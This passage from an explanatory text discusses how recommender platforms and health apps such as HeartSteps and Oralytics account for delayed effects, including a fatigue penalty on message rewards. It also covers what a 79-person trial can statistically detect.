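In an auction, leaks between the treatment and control groups can also exaggerate a gain. If recommendations to the treatment group use up an advertiser's budget, the control group may see fewer of that advertiser's items and convert less often. Xu and colleagues assume that users do not influence one another, which excludes such effects.

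Companies also choose which tests to publish. Their employees wrote most of these papers, and Spotify adopted its new method widely after the first test succeeded. A company that found no benefit from a longer horizon would have less reason to publish the result. The published gains show that ignoring later behaviour can worsen recommendations on large platforms, but they are probably larger than what companies typically gain from using a longer horizon.

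### Walking suggestions

Designers of health apps usually expect delayed effects from the start. Gazi and colleagues describe such effects for HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks. Too many suggestions can burden users, make them stop noticing the messages, or lead them to abandon the app.

An early study of HeartSteps followed 37 healthy but sedentary adults for 42 days. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao and colleagues (2019) used its data to design a learning algorithm for a second trial, which lasted 90 days for each participant. They used the data to choose the algorithm's features, set its prior and build a simulator for testing it. The participants in the new trial had blood pressure in the range for stage 1 hypertension, so the prior was based on data from a rather different group.

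The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling for contextual bandits, with an added term that approximates a message's effect on future rewards. This term serves as η in the threshold rule derived earlier. HeartSteps estimates it from the messages the user has already received, which is much easier than learning how every feature of the user's situation will change.

Gazi and colleagues count four deployments of HeartSteps and note that the participants, technology and messages changed between them. Comparing the deployments therefore cannot isolate the algorithm's effect.

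### A penalty for too many toothbrushing messages

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, adjusts the reward instead. Trella and colleagues measure brushing quality as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, capped at 180. The algorithm learns from this number minus a penalty, but the researchers judge its success by brushing quality alone.

The penalty applies only when the app sends a message. It depends on two weighted averages over the last 14 decisions, which cover a week. One is of brushing quality, and the other is of messages, with 1 for a message and 0 for none. Each decision has 13/14 of the weight of the one after it. The penalty is the sum of two parts:

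- ξ₁, if the average brushing quality is above 111 seconds and the average for messages is above 0.5;
- ξ₂, if the average for messages is above 0.8, however well the user brushes.

The lower threshold for good brushers reflects a belief that they tire of reminders sooner. Suppose a good brusher received seven messages in the past week. If they came at the last seven decisions, her message average is 0.63 and another message incurs the penalty ξ₁. If they came at the seven decisions before those, the average is 0.37 and there is no penalty.

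The HeartSteps term depends only on past messages, while this penalty also depends on how the user has been brushing. Both apps use the designers' beliefs about fatigue instead of a full model of how users change. Trella and colleagues expected to have too little data for such a model. They also worried that an MDP algorithm might run less reliably, which matters because researchers cannot easily change the algorithm once a clinical trial has begun.

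Trella and colleagues found that contextual bandits were used in many other health studies, which dealt with physical activity, weight loss and mental illness. One of the exceptions, a physical activity study, used an MDP and learned its policy from existing data before deployment.

### What a trial of 79 people can detect

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each of whom took part for 70 days. At two decisions per participant per day, the total was about 11,000 decisions. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the trial had one arm, in which every participant received the app.

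This design is better for measuring immediate effects than slow ones. The algorithm randomly decides, with known probabilities, whether to send a message, so researchers can compare brushing after a message with brushing at similar times without one.

As with the carryover between articles, messages can look helpful in such a comparison even if fatigue lowers a user's average brushing time. Researchers could look for fatigue by comparing periods when the user happened to receive more or fewer messages, but those comparisons are much noisier.

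A more direct test would assign some users to the full algorithm and others to the same algorithm without the penalty, but it would need many more people. Suppose users' average brushing times vary with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and the penalty improves brushing by 5 seconds, about as much as combining all users' data did in the earlier simulations. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,000 users in each group. With 79 users, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 25 seconds or more.
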